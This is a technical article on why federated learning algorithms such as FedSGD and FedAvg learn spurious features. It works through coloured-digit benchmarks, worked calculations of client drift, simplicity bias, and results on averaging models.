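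More varied training data did not help. On AG News, Venkateswaran and colleagues raised the number of training distributions from two to eight, each with a different correlation above 80% between punctuation and label. FedAvg's test accuracy went from 61.3% to 60.0%. The additional distributions provided more evidence that this correlation was unstable, but punctuation remained a good predictor in all of them, and FedAvg continued to use it.

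The networks were very small, with hidden layers of 50 units, and the misleading features were artificial. These experiments show that the failure occurs in several kinds of data when a strong enough misleading feature is added, but not how often such features occur naturally.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Németh and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on federated learning had rarely studied spurious correlations, and there are few recent replications. The benchmark is still in use. For example, *GRIT* (2025), a study of pooled training, keeps its 25% label noise and flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

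*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) has the clearest recent federated result. It divides coloured digits among ten clients and trains ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, for 100 rounds. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the training images and 50% of the test images, so the correlation disappears in the test rather than reversing.

The paper divides the test images into four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, and reports accuracy on the worst group. A rule based only on colour would score 0% on that group, because it misclassifies every image whose colour doesn't match its label, and 50% on average. Ordinary federated training scored 0.19% on the worst group and 53.00% on average. The worst-group score shows that the model almost always followed colour, whereas the average alone could be mistaken for guessing.

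This result is in one way more surprising than the original. The paper describes no label noise, so a rule based on shape would be right every time, in both training and testing. The network still learned colour, even though colour predicts the training labels less well than shape does, whereas in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues it predicts them better. The paper attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. With more than 100 rounds, the network might eventually have learned shape as well.

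Test accuracy does not collapse on every dataset with coloured digits. In *Federated Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), FedAvg scored 89.39% and 89.97% on two versions of a dataset called ColorMNIST. This dataset must be easier than the standard version, where a model that ignored colour could reach only 75% on the test client and one that followed colour would do far worse. Datasets with similar names may differ considerably, so scores on them are comparable only if the label noise and flip rates match.

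The same paper also tests more directly what FedAvg's model uses. It trains the model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then masks the animal or vehicle and leaves only the background. The model still makes confident predictions. This result is easier to interpret than the LIME picture because the masked object can't influence the prediction.

### The same collapse with pooled data

All these results are consistent with two explanations. Federation might cause the collapse, perhaps because the server works only with averages of the clients' updates. Or the cause might be the goal of minimising average loss, which FedSGD and FedAvg share with ordinary training. Training on the pooled data can distinguish between these explanations because it also minimises average loss, but without federation.

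Pooling the data did not prevent the collapse on SST-2, where pooled training reached 85.6% accuracy in training and 9.6% in the test, the same test accuracy as FedAvg. Both models would get this test score if they classified sentences by punctuation alone, since they would be right only on the roughly 84 of the 873 test sentences whose punctuation matched the label.

On the other four datasets, the pooled models scored 1.5 to 3.1 points higher than FedAvg in the test. Federation may therefore have slightly increased the loss of accuracy, although the difference for Water Quality is within the variation between runs. The pooled models still scored 15 to 23 points below the control, so most of the loss occurred without federation.

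Test accuracy on the coloured digits also collapses when the data are pooled. In the original pooled experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A general rule could reach at most 85% in training, so this network had probably memorised some labels too. Francis and colleagues tried an arrangement between pooling and FedAvg, in which clients sent the server their labels and the network's internal representations of their images, and the server minimised the average loss over all of them. This gave 82.97% in training and 10.2% in the test, compared with 80.3% and 11% for FedAvg.

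These experiments therefore do not show that federation causes the collapse, but they do not rule out that it could in other circumstances. All of them use a feature whose correlation with the label has the same sign throughout the training data. Pooled training and FedAvg might behave differently in case (b), where the correlations can cancel when the data are pooled.

In case (a), test accuracy collapses even without combining the clients. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* also reports networks trained on only one of the two coloured-digit environments. The network trained on the environment with a flip rate of 0.2 scored 10.86% in the test, and the one trained on the environment with a rate of 0.1 scored 10.05%. Each client's data are enough for a network to learn the colour rule, and there is no reason to expect that averaging two models that both follow colour would remove it.

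## Why FedSGD learns the spurious feature

Pooled and federated training fail in the same way on the coloured digits because FedSGD minimises the pooled loss, and a model can lower that loss more by using colour than by using shape.

1. The weighted average of the clients' gradients is the gradient of the pooled loss.
2. The pooled loss is lowest for the model that best predicts the labels in the pooled data, whatever features it uses.
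3. In the pooled data, colour predicts the label better than shape does.
4. The model with the lowest pooled loss therefore follows colour when colour and shape disagree.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any federation. Step 3 depends on the flip rates, the label noise and the amount of data on each client, so we can use a short calculation to find which values cause the failure.

### The same path as pooled training

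When every client participates, FedSGD takes the same steps as gradient descent on the pooled data, so if pooled training tends to learn one feature before another, FedSGD does too.

If the server picks clients at random each round, the averaged gradient still equals the pooled gradient in expectation, as McMahan and colleagues point out. They also warn that a client's availability can depend on its data. For example, speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times. When availability depends on the data, FedSGD minimises a loss that gives extra weight to the clients that take part most often.

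### The best model for the pooled digits

Classifiers usually train on log loss, which is −ln r when the model gives the correct label a probability of r. Take all the images with one combination of colour and shape, and let q be the fraction of them with label 1. If the model gives each of them a probability r of having label 1, their average loss is

−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

This is lowest at r = q, so the best model reproduces the label frequencies of the pooled data. The formula does not depend on which client an image came from.

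In the benchmark, label noise and colour flips are separate random events, so colour and shape are independent given the label. The two labels are about equally common. Under these conditions, the log-odds from the two features add, where log-odds means the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of label 1 to the probability of label 0.

- Colour contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, with a plus sign for red and a minus sign for green.
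- Shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, with a plus sign for the digits 5 to 9 and a minus sign for 0 to 4.

The table shows the four combinations, with totals calculated from unrounded values.

| Colour | Digit | Log-odds of label 1 | Probability of label 1 | Prediction | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 to 9 | +2.83 | 94.4% | 1 | 33.75% |
| Red | 0 to 4 | +0.64 | 65.4% | 1 | 16.25% |
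| Green | 5 to 9 | −0.64 | 34.6% | 0 | 16.25% |
| Green | 0 to 4 | −2.83 | 5.6% | 0 | 33.75% |

Colour and shape disagree in the two middle rows, and the prediction follows colour both times, with about 65% confidence. Shape affects the model's confidence but never changes its prediction.

Squared error gives the same result as log loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and minimised the squared error. Their model's outputs run from −1 to 1, and the best values are ±0.8889 when the features agree and ±0.3077 when they disagree. These correspond to the same confidences as log loss gives, 94.4% and 65.4%.

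On a client with a flip rate of 0.9, the model is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a model that uses only shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs 0. Part of the loss comes from overconfidence. Colour and shape agree on 30% of that client's images, and the model classifies all of these with 94% confidence but gets only a quarter of them right.

Colour also outweighs shape on each training client alone. Its log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on the first client and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on the second, both above the 1.10 for shape. This explains why networks trained on a single environment failed in the same way.

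Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example with continuous quantities. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ and X₂ is X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 on one client and 20 on another, the weight on X₂ is 0.91 on the first and 0.95 on the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from both clients gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 and X₁, the cause, a weight of only 0.06. The prediction is then badly wrong on a client where something else changes X₂. A prediction from X₁ alone would be unaffected.

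### What averaging discards

The clients' gradients contain evidence against colour from the first round. A simple example is a model with one weight for shape and one for colour, both starting at zero. On a client where a feature is wrong with probability p, the first gradient step raises that feature's weight by (1 − 2p)/2 times the step size.

| | Increase in shape weight | Increase in colour weight |
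|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (flip rate 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Client 2 (flip rate 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two clients' gradients are identical for shape but different for colour, and this distinguishes the invariant feature from the spurious one. FedSGD updates the model using only the averages in the bottom row, which would be the same if both clients had sent 0.35 for colour.

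FedSGD would therefore learn the same model in all three of the following federations, apart from random variation in the data. In each one, the clients have the same number of examples and 25% label noise.

- Two clients have flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1.
- Two clients both have a flip rate of 0.15.
- Fifteen clients have a flip rate of 0.1, and a sixteenth has a flip rate of 0.9.

The pooled flip rate is 0.15 in each federation. In the second federation, nothing suggests that colour is unreliable. In the third, the colours are reversed on one training client, and the model gets about 90% of that client's images wrong.

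The disagreement is still there at the end of training. In the benchmark, the best weights for client 1 alone are 1.10 on shape and 1.39 on colour, while for client 2 they are 1.10 and 2.20. The pooled loss is lowest at 1.10 and 1.73. At that point, client 1's gradient would lower the colour weight by 0.043 times the step size and client 2's would raise it by the same amount. The average is zero, so training stops. (The gradients also differ slightly on shape there, by 0.015 in each direction, to compensate for a colour weight that suits neither client.)

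*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) compares averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern that appears in any one environment contributes to the update. Its example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, red arrows mark the winning moves, and in the other, a previous owner has written in the solutions. A learner could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows or the handwriting, but this would not help with a third book that has neither.

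The chess books are an example of case (c), where each client has its own spurious feature. Suppose a white square appears on only one of five equal clients, and its position predicts the label there with 90% accuracy. The other four clients' gradients for this feature are zero, so averaging divides the first client's gradient by five and the model learns the feature more slowly. The best weight for the feature is still ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, because the other clients have no counterexamples.

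### When opposite correlations cancel

The best model predicts from colour when the log-odds for colour are larger in magnitude than those for shape. With 25% label noise, this happens when the pooled flip rate is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Between these limits, the best model predicts from shape.

Two equal clients with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, an example of case (b), have a pooled flip rate of 0.5, so the log-odds for colour are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The two gradients for colour cancel exactly, and FedSGD learns to use only shape. Averaging prevents the failure here, since a model trained on either client alone would rely on colour.

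If the clients hold different amounts of data, the cancellation is only partial. When the client with a flip rate of 0.1 holds a fraction s of all the data, the pooled flip rate is 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.8s, which falls below 0.25 once s exceeds 0.8125.

| First client's share of the data | Pooled flip rate | Weight on colour | What decides the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Shape alone |
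| 70% | 0.34 | 0.66 | Shape, with colour affecting confidence |
| 81.25% | 0.25 | 1.10 | A tie when colour and shape disagree |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.52 | Colour |

By symmetry, the model follows colour in the opposite direction if the first client holds less than 18.75% of the data. Uneven participation has the same effect as uneven data. If two clients hold equal amounts of data but only one participates in each round, the final model will tend to follow colour when the client with reversed colours participates in fewer than 18.75% of rounds.

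Experiments with pooled data agree with the calculation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) divided the coloured digits evenly among three environments, trained on two and tested on the third. The table gives the results for ordinary training on the average loss.

| Flip rates in training | Pooled flip rate | Flip rate in test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
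| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 73.2% |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 72.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 10.0% |

Accuracy is close to the 75% limit for shape when the training data includes a reversed environment, but without one the model relies on colour and fails. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) reports nearly the same figures: 72.9%, 71.7% and 10.0%.

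These results depend partly on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose training settings such as the step size. For the accuracies above, they chose the settings that worked best on held-out images from the training environments. They also tried training on one environment and choosing the settings that worked best on the other, which reduced the first two accuracies to between 46% and 47%. A network that learned colour from an environment with a flip rate of 0.1 would score only 10% in validation on one with a rate of 0.9, so this method probably favoured settings under which the network learned very little. For the model trained on flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, accuracy on the reversed environment was only 30.0% even when they picked the settings that did best on that environment.

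The cancellation also requires that the images do not reveal which client they came from. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the best possible prediction for data from several environments e as

p(y|x) = Σₑ p(y|x, e) p(e|x).

A model of this kind infers the environment from the image and applies the rule that works in that environment. If nothing in the image identifies the environment, p(e|x) equals the environment's share of the data, and opposite correlations can cancel. If every image carries its hospital's mark, as chest X-rays can, the model could learn that red means label 1 with one mark and label 0 with the other. It would be right 90% of the time on both training clients. Its behaviour on a client with an unfamiliar mark would be hard to predict.

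Marty and colleagues tested a version of this with coloured digits. They added a watermark in the last column of pixels, using a different set of patterns for each environment. Networks relied mainly on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they learned the watermarks and relied on shape less.

When shape is more reliable than colour on average, colour does not affect the model's accuracy but can affect its confidence. Kamath and colleagues give an example with 10% label noise and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. The best pooled model always predicts the label that shape indicates, with 97% confidence when colour agrees with shape and 72% when it doesn't. On a client with a flip rate of 0.9, its accuracy is still 90%, but its squared loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28. The loss of a model that uses only shape stays at 0.18.

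On that client, the model is also more confident where it is less accurate. When colour and shape agree, its average confidence is 97%, but it is right only half the time. Its confidence falls to 72% when they disagree, though it is then right almost 99% of the time. If a hospital used such a model and sent only the low-confidence cases to a doctor, the doctor would check the wrong patients, even though the model's accuracy would look fine.

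### Whether the model is simply optimal

One could object that FedSGD works correctly when it learns to use colour, because colour is the best predictor in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that training on average loss always assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. If the assumption holds, no model can be expected to beat the one that uses colour.

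Using shape gives up some accuracy on familiar clients, which is worthwhile only if enough new clients have reversed colours. Suppose a fraction f of new clients have a flip rate of 0.9 and the rest resemble the pooled training data. The colour rule's average accuracy is then 85 − 75f percent, compared with 75% for the shape rule. The shape rule is better if f is more than 2/15, or about 13%.

But this objection depends on the pooled data being all the information available. The training examples came from separate clients, and FedSGD did not use the information about which client each example came from. McMahan and colleagues present this as a privacy advantage. The server doesn't need to know where an update came from, so clients can send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor.

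Averaging across clients loses the same information as shuffling pooled data does. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that MNIST was shuffled in this way. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the dataset mixed them so that the training and test sets would have similar writers.

FedSGD learns the same model in the federation with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 as in the one with two rates of 0.15, so it cannot be using the variation in colour's reliability across clients. That variation matters because it gives some reason to doubt that colour will be reliable elsewhere. When colour is equally reliable on every client, there is no sign that it will fail elsewhere, so using it is reasonable.

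This reply shows that FedSGD's model is optimal only for a version of the problem that leaves out relevant information, but it doesn't prove that a model should ignore colour. The difference between flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 is weak evidence that a client with a flip rate of 0.9 exists. To reject colour, one has to assume that a correlation varying slightly between known clients may vary much more on new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider assumptions of this kind untestable too.

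Different clients may also be able to use different rules. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a method that uses a set of images from the new environment to select a model. It kept nearly all the accuracy on familiar environments and matched the shape-based model on the reversed one. With coloured digits, unlabelled images can reveal the reversal, because colour and shape agree on 67.5% of the training images but only 30% of the reversed client's images.

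### Networks prefer simple features

The explanation so far assumes that training finds the model with the lowest pooled loss. It does not explain the 2026 experiment in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, where the network relied on colour even though shape predicted every label and colour predicted only 80% of them.

The two-feature model is misleading in this case because it receives shape and colour as inputs. Without label noise, its first step would raise the shape weight by 0.50 and the colour weight by 0.30, so shape would have the larger weight from the start. A real network has to compute both features from pixels. It can recognise red or green by summing the brightness in each colour channel, but to tell a 4 from a 9 it must learn the spatial arrangement of many pixels.

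Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data using that feature. The simplest feature needs only a single threshold. For the more complex ones, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs several pieces.

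When all the features predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Randomising all the complex features had no effect on their predictions, while randomising the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The researchers also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, where the weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a general definition of features for such networks and established the bias more rigorously.

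Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images. They placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, classified the pairs perfectly using only the digit, and swapping the photographs made no difference. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

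Another of their experiments is closer to the coloured digits without label noise. The simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it reached about 95%, and randomising that feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. An extensive search over training settings did not change this.

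Training accuracy in that experiment was between 98% and almost 100%, so the networks had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify. Parascandolo and colleagues explain that learning stops once the training loss is low enough, so a network that got there with spurious patterns will not go on to learn the invariant ones. FedSGD makes the same updates as gradient descent on the pooled data, so it can also stop before learning the invariant patterns.

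More data can sometimes overcome the preference. Marty and colleagues treat training as a form of compression, in which the total cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the labels with the model's help. The cost of the model is fixed, but the cost of the labels grows with the number of examples. A more complex feature therefore becomes worthwhile at

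N = (extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per label).

If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, each label still takes about 0.72 bits to describe once the colour is known, compared with none for a shape that always predicts it correctly. If a model that uses shape takes 7,200 more bits to describe than one that uses colour, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 10,000 images.

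The researchers estimated how hard a feature is to learn by measuring how much data a network needed to learn it. They trained networks on different amounts of coloured-digit data and recorded when each network began to rely more on another feature. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually. Adding noise to the colour made the networks switch to shape earlier.

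The theory also suggests that pretraining could help. A network that has already learned about shapes from other images needs fewer extra bits to use them, so it could switch to them with less data.

None of this would help on the standard benchmark, where colour is both simpler and a better predictor than shape. Switching from colour to shape there increases the number of bits needed per label, so more data from the same clients would only favour colour more strongly.

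## What several local steps change in FedAvg

When FedAvg clients take more than one local step between rounds, the average of their changes is no longer a step along the gradient of the pooled loss, so FedAvg can settle on a different model than pooled training would. That model could rely on a spurious feature more or less than FedSGD's model does.

The difference comes from client drift. Before the server averages the clients' copies of the model, each copy moves towards its own client's optimum, and some move further than others. The result can be worked out exactly for a model with a single weight.

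### Where FedAvg settles

Let w be the weight on a spurious feature such as colour, and suppose that client k's loss is

Fₖ(w) = (aₖ/2)(w − bₖ)².

Here bₖ is the client's optimum, the weight it would reach by training alone. The optimum is positive if red goes with label 1 on that client, negative if red goes with label 0, and zero if colour does not help predict the label. The curvature aₖ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of the optimum. In linear regression it equals the average squared value of the feature, so a client with more vivid colours has a larger curvature.

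All clients have equal weight in the average, and each takes E local steps of size h, with h small enough that haₖ < 1.

1. The gradient is aₖ(w − bₖ), so one local step shrinks the distance to the client's optimum by a factor of 1 − haₖ.
2. After E steps, the remaining distance is (1 − haₖ)ᴱ times the original. The client has covered a fraction cₖ = 1 − (1 − haₖ)ᴱ of the way to its optimum.
3. Averaging the copies moves the shared weight by the mean of cₖ(bₖ − w) over the clients.
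4. Training settles where this mean is zero, which is at

w = Σₖ cₖbₖ / Σₖ cₖ.

With one local step, cₖ is haₖ, so the step size h cancels and the result is Σₖ aₖbₖ / Σₖ aₖ, which minimizes the pooled loss. As the number of local steps grows, every cₖ approaches 1 and the result approaches the plain mean of the clients' optima. Each client then almost reaches its own optimum in every round, so the steepness of its loss no longer affects the result.

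Step size matters as well as the number of steps. If hEaₖ is small for every client, cₖ is close to hEaₖ and FedAvg still settles near the pooled minimum. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) derives the same formula for models with many weights, with matrices in place of the curvatures. In an example with five clients, Patel increased the number of local steps and found that the settling point approached the plain mean when the step size was above 1/(HE), where H is the largest curvature, and the pooled minimum when it was below.

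Patel also showed that the gap between the settling point and the pooled minimum disappears if all clients have the same curvature or the same optimum. With one weight, equal curvatures give equal values of cₖ, so the pooled minimum and the plain mean coincide, and the number of local steps makes no difference.

The benefit of drift is speed. Charles and Konečný (2021) proved in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* that, with quadratic losses, a round of FedAvg is equivalent to a gradient step on a different loss, which they call a surrogate. For the single weight, the surrogate's curvature is cₖ/h instead of aₖ. For two clients with curvatures of 4 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, ten local steps change the curvatures to 9.9 and 6.5. Covering 99% of the distance to the settling point then takes 3 rounds, compared with 17 rounds with one local step per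 round at the same step size.

Charles and Konečný conclude that local steps make training converge faster, but to a less accurate point, meaning one with a higher loss on the training clients. They observed the same trade-off in experiments with non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have. But if the pooled minimum relies on a spurious feature, a point some distance from it might do better on a held-out client.

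### Correlations in the same direction

The settling point is a weighted average of the clients' optima, with all weights positive, so it lies between the smallest and largest optima. In case (a), where colour suggests the same label on every client, all the optima are positive, so no number of local steps can bring the weight on colour to zero.

For the standard coloured digits, drift has no effect on a model that uses only colour. If colour and label both take the values −1 and 1 and the loss is squared error, each client's loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 1 − 2p. The two training clients have optima of 0.6 and 0.8, and FedAvg converges to 0.7 however many local steps the clients take.

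Adding shape as a second feature changes the result only slightly. The table uses Kamath and colleagues' two-bit version of the digits, with 25% label noise.

| Training | Shape weight | Colour weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 alone (flip rate 0.2) | 0.352 | 0.495 | 0.143 |
| Client 2 alone (flip rate 0.1) | 0.214 | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| FedAvg, one local step | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.308 |
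| FedAvg, very many local steps | 0.283 | 0.604 | 0.321 |

This kind of model follows colour whenever the colour weight is larger than the shape weight. In this example, the difference between the two weights changes independently of their sum, so the one-weight formula applies to it. The difference must end up between 0.143 and 0.500, so colour decides the prediction however long the clients train locally. This agrees with the benchmark results, where FedSGD and FedAvg scored nearly the same.

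### Correlations in opposite directions

In case (b), some optima are positive and others negative, so a weighted average can fall anywhere between them, including at zero. Suppose one client has a curvature of 4 and an optimum of +1, and the other has a curvature of 1 and an optimum of −1, as would happen if the colours were twice as vivid on the first client. The pooled minimum is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the plain mean is 0, so local steps reduce the model's reliance on colour here.

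Other optima give the opposite result. The table shows where FedAvg settles for three pairs of optima, with the same curvatures of 4 and 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Local steps | Optima +1 and −1 | Optima +0.25 and −1 | Optima +0.5 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.39 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 0.06 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.25 |

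In the middle column, the correlations cancel exactly in the pooled loss, so FedSGD would ignore colour. Local steps undo this cancellation because they give the client with the flatter loss as much influence as the other. In the last column, the weight passes through zero between six and seven local steps and then grows in the other direction. Six steps would be the best choice there, but identifying it would require knowing the clients' optima and which features were spurious. The formula is the same for invariant and spurious features, so drift has no tendency to favour the invariant ones.

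Drift can also reduce the weight on an invariant feature, even when the weights on the spurious feature cancel. In the two-bit version of the digits, with two clients whose flip rates are 0.1 and 0.9, FedSGD settles on a shape weight of 0.5 and a colour weight of 0. Each client training alone would reach a shape weight of only 0.21, because it can also rely on colour, with a weight of 0.71 that is positive for one client and negative for the other. Averaging cancels the colour weights but does not restore the shape weight, which falls towards 0.21 as the number of local steps increases.

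The resulting model still predicts the label that shape indicates and is right 75% of the time. But its outputs are too close to zero, and its squared loss is 0.416 instead of 0.375. The effect could be worse in a deep network, since the cancellation relies on the model being linear. Averaging the weights of two networks that follow colour in opposite directions might not produce a network that ignores colour.

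*Every Client Is an Environment* tests cancellation on real traffic speeds from Los Angeles, with an artificial spurious input. To create this input for each of 30 clients, the researchers multiplied the future speed by that client's correlation strength and added noise. The model's shared part, which the paper calls a prototype, consists of one weight on past speeds and one on the artificial input. In each of 60 rounds, clients updated the prototype on their own data and the server averaged their versions. The researchers then measured leakage, the size of the artificial input's weight divided by the prototype's length as a vector. Leakage ranges from 0, when the artificial input has no weight, to 1, when only that input has weight.

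When the strengths averaged zero across clients, leakage in the averaged prototype stayed near zero, even as the magnitude on individual clients rose from 0.3 to 1.5. Clients that trained alone relied increasingly on the artificial input as the magnitude rose. When the average strength rose from 0 to 1, with the variation between clients held at 0.5, leakage in the averaged prototype rose roughly in proportion.

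The paper also gives a theoretical bound of the same form, in which the error of the shared prototypes is at most a multiple of the weighted mean of the clients' deviations. Large deviations are therefore harmless if they cancel. This supports the distinction between cases (a) and (b), because correlations that all have the same sign cannot average to zero.

The experiment is less informative about drift. Half of the clients had a positive strength and half a negative one. When the average was zero, the two halves had strengths of equal size and therefore equal curvatures, so the one-weight formula predicts exact cancellation for any number of local steps. Giving one half more variable inputs would make the test harder to pass. Each client also kept its own scale and offset, so the experiment averaged only part of the model, whereas FedAvg averages all of it.

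### A different spurious feature on each client

Researchers disagree about case (c), where each client has its own misleading feature. Some think the averaged model collects all these features, and others think it loses them.

Tenison, Francis and Rish (2021), in *Gradient-Masked Federated Optimization*, take the first view and argue that FedAvg combines the separate optima of its clients. They illustrate this with the loss surfaces of two fictional clients, each with two minima. The deeper minimum is in a different place for each client, while the shallower one is in the same place for both. A model at the shared minimum would generalise better, but the average of the two surfaces is lowest at the two deep minima.

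The drawing shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on how deep the minima are. A model at one client's deep minimum has a high loss on the other client. If that loss were high enough, the shared minimum would have the lower average loss.

The argument also has little to do with local steps. It relies on equating the averaged model's loss with the average of the clients' losses. For a linear model with one input x and squared error, the averaged model's loss is lower than that average by (w_A − w_B)²x²/4, where w_A and w_B are the two clients' weights. Tenison and colleagues note that the gap is negligible when the weights are small or the clients' models are similar. But when the models are similar, they have drifted little, and FedAvg behaves much like FedSGD. The sewing therefore comes from minimising average loss, which both algorithms do.

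Their experiments used coloured digits. In one version with ten classes, each digit had its own foreground and background colours, and each client held only two of the digits, which is close to case (c). On images with random colours, FedAvg did worse than their method, which masks gradients that disagree between clients. They did not vary the number of local epochs (passes through a client's data), so we cannot tell from the results whether local steps made the sewing better or worse.

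Tang and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that clients training in isolation fit their local spurious features, but that FedAvg's repeated averaging removes these features because only the invariant ones are common to all clients.

Their experiments support the first half of this argument. They trained separate networks for five clients, two of which had images with added textures that revealed the label. One of these two clients' networks scored 100% on its own client's data but only 27.1% on the global test set, compared with 38.4% to 42.3% for the networks of the three clean clients. The researchers also estimated how much information the networks' internal features contained about the label, and found less in features from isolated training than in features that combined all the clients' networks.

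The second half remains untested. Tang and colleagues combine networks by joining the outputs of their layers and training further layers on top, rather than by averaging weights. They also ran FedAvg, but for only one round, because their paper is about federated learning with minimal communication. FedAvg reached 43.67% on a standard set of photographs, while averaging the predictions of the five separate networks gave 79.91%. These scores don't measure what repeated averaging would filter out.

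Better evidence that averaging can remove unshared features comes from language models. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each copy a different shortcut based on special tokens in the text. In one shortcut, the order of two tokens determined the label. Every copy learned its shortcut almost perfectly.

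Averaging the weights of six copies lowered accuracy on the shortcuts to around chance and raised accuracy on ordinary reviews above that of the individual copies. A single model trained on the combined data lost only a few of the shortcuts. In another experiment, two copies shared one shortcut and each had one of its own. Their average kept the shared shortcut and mostly lost the others.

Zaman and colleagues obtained a similar result with social biases. They trained one model on tweets where the author's gender correlated with the label and another on tweets where the author's age did. Averaging such models reduced the biases by up to 68% without hurting performance on the task.

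These experiments averaged the models only once, whereas FedAvg returns the average to the clients and trains again. The one-weight example suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a white square appears on only one of five clients, and b is that client's optimum for the feature. The other four clients have zero curvature for the feature, so they leave its weight unchanged.

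If the weight starts at zero and the first client trains to its optimum, the first average is b/5. In the next round, the client starts from b/5 and moves the weight back to b, so the second average is 0.36b. The average reaches 0.67b after five rounds and 0.89b after ten. A single round of averaging removes most of the weight, but repeated rounds bring it back. The number of local steps affects only how quickly this happens.

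The outcome is different if the other four clients also have white squares, but in random positions. If all curvatures are equal and those clients' optima are zero, the weight settles at b/5. Repeated averaging therefore filters out a local feature if the other clients have counterexamples to it, but not if the feature is missing from their data. This limits the argument of Tang and colleagues, who expect filtering because the other clients never encounter the feature. They could still be right about deep networks, where the weights that detect a white square may also serve other purposes, so clients without the square might overwrite them during their local steps.

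The language-model experiment mixes these situations. The shortcuts used the same special tokens in incompatible ways, so one copy's training data could contain counterexamples to another's shortcut. It would be useful to know how much of the forgetting remains when the shortcuts have nothing in common and the copies go through many rounds.

### Averaging models with different weaknesses

Averaging can improve accuracy on new data even without removing any spurious feature. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) explains this with two models that distinguish dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. In the training photographs, dogs are black and indoors, cows are spotted and on grass, and camels are brown and on sand.

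The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass. The model that uses the background gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The model that uses fur gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the averaged prediction is correct. The two models agree about the shape and make different mistakes, so averaging keeps the score for dog and halves the score for each wrong answer.

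The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose a model uses two invariant features and three spurious ones, and each spurious feature has a 30% chance of pointing to a particular wrong class on new data. Ignoring ties, the model predicts that class only if all three spurious features point to it, which has a probability of 2.7%. Combining two such models that share no features gives four invariant features and six spurious ones. The combined model predicts that class only if at least five of the six spurious features point to it, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

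Lin and colleagues tested this on digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training. They trained two networks from different starting weights, and each learned to use a different subset of the patches. When they replaced each patch's colour with a random one 70% of the time, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and the average of their predictions scored 78.6%. At 90%, averaging raised the score by less, from about 26% to 29.3%.

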